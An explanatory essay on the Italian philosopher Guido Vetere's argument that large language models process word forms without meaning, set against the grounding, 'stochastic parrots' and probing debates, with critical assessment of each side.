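# Guido Vetere on whether large language models understand language

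## Guido Vetere and his writing on language models

Guido Vetere is an Italian philosopher of language who has spent most of his working life building language technology. Since at least 2021 he has argued that large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, process the forms of words in isolation from their meanings and from the things they are about. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and their developers usually train them further to follow instructions. Linguists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such systems understand what they produce. In Italy the question has reached books for the general reader. *Critica di Chatgpt* (Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi, 2025) opens with a chapter on how the system works and on what it would take to grasp the meaning of things and talk about them.

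Vetere's emphasis has changed over the years. In *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, a May 2026 message to a mailing list, Vetere (2026) called a version of the best-known critique of language models philosophically naive, but held that the problem of what gives words their meaning remains. That critique calls the models "stochastic parrots", a label from 2021 for a machine that strings words together by probability without meaning anything by them.

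### Philosophy, IBM and Isagog

Vetere earned his degree in philosophy of language at Sapienza University in Rome under Tullio De Mauro, with a dissertation on computational linguistics, according to *Guido Vetere*, a profile by the translation company Translated. De Mauro, a linguist, translated Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* into Italian and annotated it. Saussure's theory of the sign supplies much of the vocabulary Vetere now uses to criticise AI, and he had that vocabulary long before language models existed.

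Vetere spent most of his career at IBM Italia, where he led the Center for Advanced Studies in Rome and Trento. He has since taught artificial intelligence as an adjunct professor at Guglielmo Marconi University. Translated lists his research interests as logic, knowledge representation, automated reasoning, and computational models and resources for language. Knowledge representation means writing down what people know about a domain in a form a computer can reason over. It belongs to the older, symbolic side of AI, in which people define the categories and rules instead of having a neural network estimate them from data.

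Vetere also runs a company, Isagog, which he founded (La Voce di New York, *Intelligenza artificiale meraviglie e pericoli*, 2023). The journalist Luca De Biase calls it an AI boutique in *Guido Vetere e la libertà di scelta nel mondo dell'AI* (2026). One of its projects is MeMa, short for Memoria Manifesta, a system for exploring the archive of the left-wing daily *il manifesto*. The artists Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico conceived it. Persico explained in the newspaper (*Mema, un'IA cyberdiversa*, 2023) that since 2021 MeMa had taken the title of each new article, searched the digital archive for linguistic connections, and listed the older pieces it found below the new one. Isagog joined in February 2023 to help the newsroom and Persico's group develop a new version. Iaconesi had died in July 2022, and in June 2023 Vetere told the same mailing list that he was now looking after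 the project (*Memoria Manifesta, e memoria di Salvatore*, 2023). He pointed its readers to a piece in *il manifesto* that included his tribute to his friend. By February 2026, Isagog and the newspaper were presenting MeMa in Rome as a model for other archives of political culture, according to the event programme (CRS, *Memoria Manifesta*, 2026).

Vetere sells AI as well as criticising it, and nobody can attribute his objections to unfamiliarity with how it works. But he isn't a disinterested judge, since the remedies he has proposed, dictionaries and formal descriptions of concepts that a computer can use, come from his own speciality.

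### How a model processes a sentence

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The dog is at the vet." most likely becomes seven tokens, the six words and the full stop. Common words usually stay whole, while a rare name such as Prosdocimo is split into several tokens. The model then represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it has learned from the contexts in which the token occurs.

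In the slides *Le nuove fabbriche del linguaggio* ("The new factories of language"), Vetere (2021) uses an early method called skip-gram to explain where the numbers come from. A network learns to guess which tokens appear near each token. Each wrong guess slightly changes the strengths of the network's connections, and the final strengths serve as the token's embedding. Words that appear near the same words therefore end up with similar numbers. Vetere gives toy embeddings of nine numbers each for *capitale* ("capital") and *città* ("city"). The first begins 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and the second begins 0.4, 0.2, 0.9, and no pair of corresponding numbers differs by more than 0.2.

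A common measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. One multiplies them entry by entry (0.5 × 0.4, then 0.1 × 0.2, and so on), adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists. For all nine entries of Vetere's example this gives:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = 2.73 / (1.73 × 1.61) ≈ 0.98

A value of 1 would mean that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same. "Dog" and "cat" have similar embeddings because both words appear near "vet", an example that Vetere borrows from Google.

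Skip-gram gives each word a single embedding for good, so that the vet who treats dogs and the verb "to vet" have to share one. A large language model starts from embeddings of this kind and then recomputes them, layer after layer, in the light of the tokens that came before. From the result it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

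P(next token = w | text so far) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. After "The dog is at the", a model might give "vet" a probability of 0.2, "door" 0.15 and "although" close to 0 (the figures are invented). During training the actual next token is known, and the penalty is −log P of that token. If that token is "vet", the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and the training procedure adjusts the connections slightly so that the penalty would be smaller next time. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

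This arithmetic involves no actual dog, whereas someone who hears the sentence at home thinks of a certain animal in a certain clinic. Vetere describes the difference with terms from the theory of signs. The signifier is the perceptible side of a sign, such as the sound of "dog" or its three letters. Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it is about, here between "the dog" and that animal. The words alone don't settle which dog is meant, so this depends on the speaker and hearer, who live with it. A sign is generally something that stands for something else, but Vetere uses the word for the whole tie between expressions, ideas and reality. In *Save the linguistic sign*, an essay for Translated's research centre, he calls this tie an intimate, if problematic, union at the core of linguistic thinking, and one that is hard for machines to accommodate.

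Grounding connects symbols to the world, so that their meaning does not depend entirely on an outside interpreter. The hearer's grounding might come from years of walking the dog, or from being able to call the clinic and ask. In 2021, Vetere claimed that models built on the distribution of words have access only to the signifier.

### The 2021 slides

*Le nuove fabbriche del linguaggio* is a slide deck dated 15 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It is on the website of the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato (CRS), a left-wing research centre in Rome. According to its subtitle, it explains how the new language technologies work, who owns them and how to occupy them. Alongside "factories" in the title, "occupy" recalls workers taking over a plant. Only two slides cover the argument about meaning, and most of the others concern economics and politics.

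Vetere begins with Facebook in Myanmar, where the company admitted in 2018 that users and systems were slow to flag hate speech and disinformation in Burmese, and said that it was investing in AI to find such posts. The example illustrates his general point that a few firms had become responsible for what happened in languages they were barely equipped to handle. He cites a forecast that the market for language processing would grow from $8.61 billion in 2018 to $80.61 billion in 2026, about 32% a year, compared with 8% for IT services as a whole. For GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2020, he gives estimated development costs of between $11 million and $27 million. Few universities or public bodies could spend that on one system. Vetere argues that customers who rent such a model over the internet contribute to monopoly and to a divide in knowledge. Running open models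 on their own machines would spread both the market and the skills more widely.

Vetere then turns to the dominance of English. One inventory in his slides lists 2,486 language models for English and 76 for Italian. Spark NLP, an open-source toolkit popular in industry, offered 214 ready-made components for English and 12 for Italian, so being open source had not been enough to close the gap. Vetere contrasts these figures with the European Union's economic output by language area, where English, after Britain's departure, ranks last of the five languages he compares. He worries that English will stop being one language among others and become the requirement for taking part in linguistic life at all.

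For Vetere, "occupying" the factories means skills, public investment and a different line of research. Under the heading "Welcome back, sign!" he recommends knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts joined by labelled relations, such as WordNet and ConceptNet. He writes that embeddings derived from them were competitive on many tasks, and that they would be easier for a society to inspect and shape, use less energy and be better suited to languages with little text. He concedes that English is far ahead here too. On a companion slide, "Welcome back, thought!", he points to work by the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues on modelling how groups of neurons might combine to produce language.

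Some of this is now dated. In his conclusion, Vetere called alternatives to the "brute force" of neural networks promising, but the large advances that followed came mostly from more brute force. The counts of models per language are also less informative now, because a single large model serves dozens of languages, including Italian. (Vetere had already noted in a slide on GPT-3 that such generators learn from multilingual text.) The complaint about ownership holds up better, since the cost of building a leading model has risen far beyond the figures he gave. None of these developments directly affects the claim about signifiers, which concerns what training gives a model access to, regardless of the model's size.

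### Prosdocimo and the body snatchers

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, Vetere (2022) warned readers in *Posso chiamarti Prosdocimo?*, a short text for CRS, not to trust its answers too much. To provoke the chatbot on personal ground, he had asked whether he might call it Prosdocimo, a name about as common in Italy as Ethelred is in England. A person would probably have asked whether he couldn't think of something more normal, but ChatGPT agreed at once. The joke is that Vetere writes about the program as if it were a person, a "he" with a mechanical aplomb and an Anglo-Saxon gift for understatement, although it doesn't respond like one. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI had trained the system to be obliging and a model trained differently might well have objected to the name, but it does show how early Vetere took up the theme.

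Asked in the summer of 2023 about the consequences for jobs, Vetere told La Voce di New York that some, such as translation, would have to change, that this had always happened, and that it need not mean unemployment if there was enough investment in training.

Vetere later opened a book with the theme of machines as persons. On 14 February 2025, Vetere (2025) announced the book, *Intelligenze aliene* ("Alien intelligences"), to the mailing list of the Nexa Center, a research centre on the internet and society at the Polytechnic of Turin. He described it as a slim volume connecting generative AI to its origins and to open questions in the twentieth-century philosophy of language. It sold well enough for an enlarged edition, apparently *Incontri ravvicinati. Intelligenze aliene*, published in 2026, which De Biase reviewed that August.

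De Biase names the criticism of anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to nonhuman things, as the first of several paths through the book, and quotes its beginning. In 1956, the year AI was born as a field, Don Siegel made *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the film, aliens copy people perfectly and replace them in their sleep. The aliens are impersonal, unfeeling and directed by remote forces, which, Vetere observes, is how Senator McCarthy imagined communists. The Italian distributors changed the drab "body snatchers" to *ultracorpi*, roughly "ultra-bodies", which added a metaphysical menace. Many films with aliens and intelligent robots followed.

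The passage traces the idea of the machine as a sinister almost-person to Cold War cinema, which gives readers some reason to distrust the alarm it causes. But this history can't settle whether a given machine has a mind, because a belief with a disreputable history may still be true. Vetere needs the argument about signs for that. The title is also less dismissive than the opening, since an alien intelligence is still an intelligence of some kind.

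De Biase admires the book for its clarity, says that it has drawn thousands of readers, and finds Vetere more fascinated by language than by the machine that simulates it. He is a sympathetic source with ties to Vetere. He was to moderate the launch of the first edition in Rome, and both men blog on Nòva100, the innovation site of the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

### A brain kept alive by words

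On that site, in *Chi sono*, Vetere describes himself in one line as working on language and technology. His blog there, *Cervelli nella vasca* ("Brains in the vat"), ranges more widely. A post of December 2025, "Useless models", discusses a mathematical model of how language models work. In February 2026 he wrote about negation, "the devil's syllable that saves us from the machines", and in May he began with the restaurant scene in *When Harry Met Sally*, in which Sally fakes an orgasm in front of a man who is sure he could tell the difference. Two posts, in March and July, concern Palantir, the American data-analysis company. In the second, he recalls that Tolkien's seeing stones, from which the company takes its name, showed only true things, but that whoever controlled one could choose which truths to show and in what order.

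The blog's name comes from a thought experiment that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). A scientist removes a brain from its body, keeps it alive in a vat of nutrients and wires it to a computer that feeds it the experiences of an ordinary life. Putnam used this scenario to ask under what conditions words refer to things, whereas Descartes had used a deceiving demon to ask how anyone could rule out being deceived in this way. Suppose a brain has always lived in a vat and has never had any contact, even indirect, with a tree. Putnam argued that when it thinks "there is a tree", its words are not about trees, even if they are the same as ours, because nothing connects them to trees. At most they are about the images or signals that the computer supplies.

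The line under the title of Vetere's blog adapts the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. In it, the reader's brain floats in a flask full of words that keep it alive. The image also suits a language model, whose only contact with the world is through text. But it is awkward for Vetere's own case. Most people know Senator McCarthy only from words, yet they can refer to him because those words trace back through books and witnesses to people who met him. A language model's training text traces back to the same witnesses, so a defender of the models can ask why a model couldn't refer to him too.

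## The argument that language models handle words without meaning

Vetere, in *Translating without signs*, gave the argument about signifiers the room it had lacked in the 2021 slides. He wrote the essay for Translated's research centre soon after ChatGPT had made language models famous, and machine translation is his test case. Without the examples, the argument runs like this:

1. A linguistic sign ties together an expression, an idea and reality.
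2. A neural network detaches the expression (the signifier) from the other two and treats it as a number.
3. From then on the network deals only in how such numbers combine.
4. No quantity of combinations can supply the missing ideas and the missing reality.
5. People use the whole sign when they understand a sentence, so the network lacks something that human understanding contains.

The second and third premises are technical, and they correctly describe what goes into the network. The word "dog" enters as a position in a list of tokens, and that position has nothing to do with dogs. But this doesn't prove much by itself, because the ear also turns spoken words into electrical pulses that don't resemble what the words refer to, and people still understand speech. The argument depends on whether later processing can recover what the input lacks, and the fourth premise denies that it can.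 That premise is partly philosophical, because it depends on what counts as having an idea, and partly empirical.

The first premise is also philosophical, and less neutral than it looks. Saussure's own sign has only two sides, a sound pattern and a concept. The third corner, the thing in the world, comes from other theorists, such as Charles Peirce. Saussure also held that a word gets its value from how it differs from other words in the language. A defender of language models can cite this view, since an embedding records little besides those differences.

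### What a text leaves out

Vetere's case for the fourth premise starts from the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist J. R. Firth summarized in 1957 as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Synonyms can replace each other, so they appear in similar sentences. The hypothesis assumes the converse, that words appearing in similar sentences have similar meanings. Vetere objects that this is a different claim and, taken literally, looks like a fallacy. ("Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences but have opposite meanings.) He still grants that, when applied to very large collections of text, the method uncovers "some vestiges" of the relations between meanings.

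Vetere then argues that children learn words by connecting them with things and situations, playing with them, and asking adults what they mean. They don't learn that cats belong with dogs from hearing both words in the same kind of sentence. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at Pisa and a longtime researcher in language processing, disagreed on the Nexa mailing list in February 2025. He wrote that children speak well before anyone teaches them grammar, and that hearing 30 million sentences in the first three years is probably enough. The figure can't be right, since it would mean a sentence every second and a half, twelve hours a day. Even if he meant words, a child needs only a tiny fraction of the language that a large model needs. This favours Vetere's account of children, though a machine might still learn the same things from far more text.

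Vetere also relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that correlations alone can't establish what causes what. Vetere finds it easy to see how this applies to language, but it is harder than he suggests, because Pearl's result concerns someone who has only observations, such as a table of who took a drug and who recovered. Written text also includes reports by people who gave the drug to one group and withheld it from another, along with their conclusions. A model trained on that text can learn those conclusions second-hand, as a student does.

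His better point is that texts are always "unsaturated", meaning that readers have to supply what the writer left out. Another member of the Nexa list, Giacomo Tesio, gave a good example in May 2026. Two friends of his found "I love you" too banal and took to saying "I hate you" instead, with smiling eyes. People who knew them found it tender, but strangers were baffled. The words alone did not convey the meaning. But the strangers had bodies, childhoods and good Italian, and lacked only one piece of information. A sentence of explanation would have given it to them, and could presumably give it to a language model too.

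Vetere gives the example of "cherry picking is an argumentative fallacy", which Google translated at the time into an Italian sentence about harvesting cherries. To avoid such errors, he argued, a machine needs semantic frames, structured descriptions of what fits with what, so that "argumentative fallacy" rules out fruit. He compared the hope that more text and more parameters would be enough to a plan to reach the moon by skyscraper because a roof is closer to the sky than a cave. For sentences like this one, more text and parameters did turn out to be enough. Current models translate the idiom correctly without hand-made frames, because they recompute the embedding of "picking" based on the words around it. At the end of the essay, Vetere appeals instead to metaphors that nobody has invented yet, which he hopes no existing text can determine.

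Vetere still thought machine translation was a field where AI could be used without restraint. Millions of texts appear every day that Natalia Ginzburg, who translated Proust into Italian, would never have agreed to translate, and a statistical approximation is good enough for most business texts. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, he compared language to an old city with very different quarters, in many of which a tool with no access to meaning can do well. His argument therefore doesn't imply that a machine without signs will perform badly, nor would poor performance confirm it.

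### Figaro in the wrong opera

In a conversation in December 2022, ChatGPT accepted the name Prosdocimo without expressing surprise. Vetere then asked whether it knew that Prosdocimo was a character in Rossini. He is the poet in *Il turco in Italia* who lacks inspiration and turns the affairs of the people around him into a plot. ChatGPT replied that he was a leading character in *The Barber of Seville* who helps Count Almaviva court Rosina, Don Bartolo's daughter. That description fits Figaro, except that Rosina is Bartolo's ward, not his daughter. Vetere corrected the error, but ChatGPT replied that Prosdocimo wasn't in *Il turco*. Vetere then asked for the opera's main characters. ChatGPT listed Prosdocimo among them, and a few lines later repeated that he wasn't in the opera. When Vetere pointed out the contradiction, the screen showed "Conversation not found".

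Vetere explains the error in two ways. Figaro appears in far more texts than the obscure poet Prosdocimo, so a question about a minor Rossini character can "collapse" onto the famous one. The system's coherence was also statistical. It imitated the turns of a conversation well, down to a well-placed "however", but had no means of detecting that it had contradicted itself. Both explanations are plausible for that early system. Vetere also claimed that the worst hoax has the same statistical properties as the deepest truth, so no algorithm working from text could ever tell them apart. His own example counts against this. Librettos, programmes and reviews all put Prosdocimo in *Il turco*, and a model trained on more of them would assign the right answer a higher probability. Text can correct this kind of error, provided that most of the people who write about the subject are well informed.

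One conversation with one early product is weak evidence about models in general. More importantly, a mistake about Figaro doesn't show that the product's words lack meaning, since an opera-goer who mixes up two Rossini plots still means Figaro by "Figaro". A perfect answer wouldn't have settled the question either, at least on Vetere's own view, because he allows that machines can do well without meaning.

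### Embeddings as word sense

Attardi made the most direct challenge to the fourth premise in May 2026, in an exchange prompted by an open letter about AI. Attardi wrote that philosophers and linguists have argued for millennia about the sense of words without producing a usable definition, and that every language-processing task needs at least a rough one. Attardi argued that contextual embeddings, which a model recomputes for each sentence, are the best representation of sense so far, and that they work. People bothered by the word "sense" could instead call these embeddings a many-sided representation of how words are used and how they resemble each other, Attardi suggested.

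Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at Rome's Tor Vergata university and one of the letter's promoters, would accept "a network of relations between terms that models their semantics". But he argued that calling this network the sense of the words projects something human onto a mechanism. For people, he said, sense depends on what their bodies experienced in the situations where they used or heard a word. He conceded that this matters less for technical terms but thought it decisive for words about feelings. Attardi challenged him to offer a better working definition, and Nardelli declined because he thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to give one. He still refused to equate human sense with a mechanism that nobody has shown to exist in humans.

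Nardelli is right that a model of something is usually different from the thing itself. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated addition is an addition, and gives the same sum. Nardelli and Attardi in effect disagree about whether meaning is like the storm or the addition, and neither gave the other a reason to change his mind. Attardi's success criterion can't settle this, because both sides agree that embeddings work. Nardelli's appeal to the body can't settle it either, unless he can say what a person blind from birth is missing when she uses the word "red" correctly all her life.

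Vetere joined the discussion on 10 May and took neither side. He wrote that recent AI bears on the problem of how words connect to the world, and that on one reading it supports expressivism, roughly the view that words get their meaning from what speakers do with them rather than from the things they name. But, he added, the fact that machines can talk without signs doesn't mean there are no signs. He was more cautious here than in the earlier essay, where he had said that computing correlations between texts could not produce an equivalent of human linguistic knowledge.

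### Looking for a world inside the network

If a network trained on text holds only facts about text, its internal numbers shouldn't contain a usable record of the things the text describes. Researchers look for such a record with a linear probe. They freeze a trained model, feed it a text, and copy out the numbers at one layer as a vector h. Then they fit a simple classifier that uses h to predict some fact about the situation in the text. For each possible state c, the probe learns only a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c. It computes w_c · h + b_c for every state, and the softmax turns these values into probabilities, as it does for tokens in the model itself. The researchers score the probe on texts they held back. Because a weighted sum can compute so little, a high score means that the model had already done most of the computation needed to infer the fact. Fitting the same kind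 of probe to an untrained network shows what score is possible without the model's training.

The best-known case is a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from 20 million artificial games of Othello, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). It was never given the board or the rules, yet nearly all the moves it produced were legal. The researchers then trained probes, which are separate classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. A linear probe got about a fifth of the squares wrong, hardly better than with an untrained network, whereas a nonlinear one got 1.7% wrong. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found why the linear probe had done so poorly. The network records whether a piece belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black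 or white, and with those labels a linear probe was right more than 99% of the time. Both teams also altered the network's internal record of a square, and the network then produced moves that fitted the altered board.

Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the work in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to see whether the result depended on one small network. Accuracy reached 99% in a test they call unsupervised grounding, and the models had learned very similar features of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, published the same year by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, was less favourable to the hypothesis. They further trained an Othello network to output whole boards. The boards it got wrong often allowed the same next moves as the right ones, so the network seemed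 to have learned little more than it needed to continue the game. Another network predicted the orbits of planets very accurately, but when the researchers retrained it to output forces, the results did not resemble Newton's law.

Othello is also a favorable case for learning from text, because a list of moves fully determines the position on the board, while no list of sentences fully determines a dog. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, covers a harder case, real places. They fitted linear probes to the internal numbers that Llama 2 models produced for the names of places around the world, and the largest model's numbers accounted for about 90% of the variation in latitude and longitude. If the fourth premise means that text teaches a network nothing about what the text describes, it is false. Vetere can still defend a narrower version. He can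 accept that the network contains a structure that fits the world but deny that the structure is *about* the world, since the researchers, not the network, say that a certain direction in h stands for the latitude of Rome.

### Whether vectors can refer

Søgaard had drawn this distinction earlier, in *Understanding Models Understanding Language* (2022), where he separated inferential from referential semantics. Inferential semantics covers what follows from what. For example, anyone who knows that Rome is south of Milan can say that Milan is north of Rome, without knowing where either city is. Referential semantics covers which things words refer to. He argued that language models can learn inferential semantics from text, and that they can also learn referential semantics, with little or no labelled data, by matching. Suppose someone has a chart of the distances between a thousand unnamed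 towns, and a satellite photograph of the same country. There may be only one way to fit the chart over the photograph. If the relations between embeddings resemble the relations between images of the things, the same kind of matching connects words to things.

Søgaard's reply requires something outside the text, such as images, to match against the relations a model has learned among words. A text-only model has only those relations, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had such models in mind when they argued in 2020 that form alone gives no access to meaning. The reply works better for systems that also process images, as the leading ones now do. It still shows that the two kinds of semantics are much closer than Vetere's essay suggests, because most of the work of connecting them is learning how words relate to one another.

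In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to show how a model could refer to things without photographs of them. They separate reference from other things called grounding, such as having a body or taking part in conversation, and argue that only reference matters to whether a model's internal states are about anything. They set two conditions for reference, taken from philosophers who explain representation by function. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as the needle of a fuel gauge moves with the petrol in the tank. Second, carrying that information must be the state's function because it was selected for doing so, as evolution selected the frog's detector for flies.

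Text can satisfy the first condition, because Rome affects what people write about Rome and their writing affects the model. The second is harder to satisfy, because training on text selects whatever helps to predict text. A model trained on the writings of people who thought the earth flat would do best by repeating that claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore emphasize the later stage, in which people rate answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. If the raters prefer true answers, training selects internal states because they track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the first stage may be enough in some limited domains. Raters also like agreeable answers, which weakens the argument. But human perception is also subject to selection pressures besides truth, and nobody concludes from this that people can't refer to things in the world.

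### Going round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reject this conclusion in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher at Yale, has long held that AI acts without understanding anything. Fontevecchia (2026) introduced him with the same thesis in *Luciano Floridi*, a September interview for the Argentine outlet Perfil.

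They draw two routes from a person with a question to a set of propositions about the world. On the human route, the person consults what others have written and interprets it. On the artificial route, the person types a prompt, a trained model produces an output, and the person interprets that. Call the person's situation h, and the sets of propositions at the end of the two routes P_human(h) and P_AI(h). The artificial route is sound if

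P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that it yields nothing that a well-informed person couldn't have drawn from reliable sources. Anything outside the set counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. In one of their cases a user asks the customer-service chatbot of the payments company Klarna for help with Python code, gets correct help, and Floridi and colleagues class this as a failure because Klarna's own documents contain nothing of the sort.

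The formalism has a use that bears on Vetere's remark about unsaturated texts. Different people can type the same prompt c′ in different situations. An answer that is safe for all of them has to lie in the intersection of their sets:

⋂ P_human(h), over all h that lead to the prompt c′

One person who asks how to get to the bank wants to withdraw money, and another wants to fish. There may be no answer that suits both, in which case any direct answer could be wrong. The prompt leaves out part of the situation, as Vetere says texts do. But that information is missing for any reader, whether a human or a language model, and either can solve the problem by asking which bank the person means.

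The argument about grounding rests on a third arrow in the diagram, which runs directly from the person to the world and represents experience. The artificial route has no such arrow. According to Floridi and colleagues, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital of France. Anything its internal states track, they track only because the people who wrote its training text had already grounded their words, and "inheritance is not possession". Floridi and colleagues give the same answer to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argued in 2022 that meaning lies largely in the relations between a system's internal states. They accept that models have such relations, but reply that in humans the relations themselves rest on sensation and on the practice of giving reasons and answering for what one says.

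The part about answering for what one says is hard to dismiss, because Alice can lose her friends' trust over a false claim in a way that a network can't. The part about inheritance is weaker, because it has trouble with the case of Senator McCarthy, whom most people know only from words. Floridi and colleagues allow that testimony and reliable documents can connect people to Paris without a visit, but nothing in their diagram explains why the same sources couldn't connect a model. They drew the artificial route without the experience arrow and assigned the interpretation of the output to the human user, so the mathematics displays their conclusion clearly but doesn't prove it.

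On 16 December 2025 Vetere discussed the paper on his blog under the title "Modelli inutili" ("Useless models"). He began with the statistician George Box's line that all models are wrong but some are useful, and the title suggests that he didn't find this one useful, though he might have been expected to welcome Floridi and colleagues as allies. In the paper, they address the possible complaint that category theory adds notation without insight, and reply that a formal description helps when people use words like "understanding" and "learning" to mean different things.

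By the following spring, Vetere had moved away from the view behind the missing arrow. On 7 May 2026 he disputed the claim that language models have no direct access to the world. He asked whether we know that the earth isn't flat because we have seen it or because we did experiments. He wrote that human knowledge is a social fact and passes through texts. This is a fair reply to Floridi and colleagues, but it also counts against the fourth premise of his own essay.

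## Vetere and the “stochastic parrots” critique

The idea that language models lack access to the world, which Vetere disputed in May 2026, has its best-known defence in *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They call everything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page or the tokens in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to convey:

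M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and the relation M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use e to convey i. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a companion to close the window. Understanding the remark means inferring that wish from the words, with help from their conventional meaning, which stays the same on every occasion. A model trained only on form is given a huge number of e's but no i's. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn M, however much text it processes.

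Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, general praise is enough for the octopus to pass as B. But when a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, the octopus can't help, because it has never had anything to connect with the words "bear" and "stick".

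Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released in 2019, and its answers were useless. Current models give sensible advice because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. The story was a poor forecast of what form alone could achieve. This doesn't refute the definition of understanding behind it, since under that definition even excellent advice about bears wouldn't count as understanding. But then the bear example is no longer evidence for anything, and the argument depends on whether the definition is a good one. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to learning from form alone, which excludes a learner that gets photographs with their captions, or programs with the results they should return.

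### The 2021 paper

The label comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published in March 2021. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They describe a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". This passage is a small part of the paper, and most of the rest concerns the energy that large models consume, training data too vast for anyone to document, and the weight such data gives to views that already dominate the internet. Bender later told *IEEE Spectrum* that she had never meant the phrase for all AI, only for language models that generate synthetic text, and that it wasn't an insult. AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* summarizes the interview.

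Vetere's slides of November 2021 had a similar balance, and he shared the premise that such a model has only signifiers to work with. But he thought it lacked the sign, which belongs to a language and to everyone who uses it, while Bender and Koller thought it lacked the intention that a speaker must have. It is easier to imagine a machine borrowing a community's signs than having intentions of its own, so Vetere's view left him more room to change his mind.

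Bender and her co-authors added that the coherence of a model's text is in the eye of the beholder, because readers can't help supplying a meaning. In May 2026 a member of the Nexa list argued instead that readers may as well take meaning from any instrument that provides it, since a photocopy of the *Divine Comedy* reads exactly like the original, and so would a copy that a monkey typed by accident. Tesio replied that people read a message to learn what its writer had in mind, and would stop reading mail from a monkey with a spell checker. For a defender of the models, the photocopy is a better example than the monkey, because its meaning does come from Dante, even though the photocopier understands nothing.

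### Parrots are deterministic

On 20 February 2024, a bug made ChatGPT produce nonsensical text. In its incident report, OpenAI described the random sampling of words and traced the fault to the step that picks the numbers representing tokens. Daniela Tafani (2024) posted the report to the Nexa list in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* and remarked that OpenAI's own engineers were describing what people call a stochastic parrot.

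Vetere answered the next morning that the phrase is an oxymoron, because parrots are notoriously deterministic, though perhaps the contradiction gives it its force. He added that nobody knew what OpenAI did internally, but he liked to think it was trying to avoid word-for-word copying so that it wouldn't have to pay *The New York Times*. Tafani replied that there was no oxymoron, because the phrase alludes to the Italian expression *a pappagallo* ("parrot-fashion"), which means saying something without understanding it and has nothing to do with the bird. She was right, and "parroting" has the same sense in English.

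Tafani also cited a 2023 paper by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues for the view that engineers had produced language dissociated from thought. Vetere thought this was an understatement. He wrote that for today's mathematicians, linguistic meaning is only a field, like those in physics, induced by expressions, including the rubbish people write on social media. He called this "expressivism on steroids", though two years later he was taking expressivism seriously.

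On 24 February he defended the models. Jeering at them was great fun, he wrote, but they had solved problems on which traditional techniques had made little progress, such as summarizing and semantic role labelling (marking who did what to whom in a sentence). This was a large concession, because he had wanted people to encode such roles for machines in semantic frames. For extracting and searching information in documents, the kind of work MeMa does, he now considered parroting a benefit, because the system ought to repeat what the documents contain. He claimed that any hallucinations would then be in the documents. This is too generous, since models sometimes add information that isn't in the source when they summarize.

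### An open letter

Early on 7 May 2026, Juan Carlos De Martin (2026), in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, told the Nexa list about an open letter with that title, "A realistic view of artificial intelligence". Nardelli was one of its promoters. The letter acknowledges impressive and unexpected results. But according to the letter, when the systems seem to reason, they are combining patterns learned from data. When they seem to know something, they are producing the output that best fits the context statistically, with no direct access to the world and no independent means of checking. The letter describes them as very good at reorganizing information already in the data, but not as building models of the world as humans do. The promoters called on academic computer scientists to explain what these technologies are and are not.

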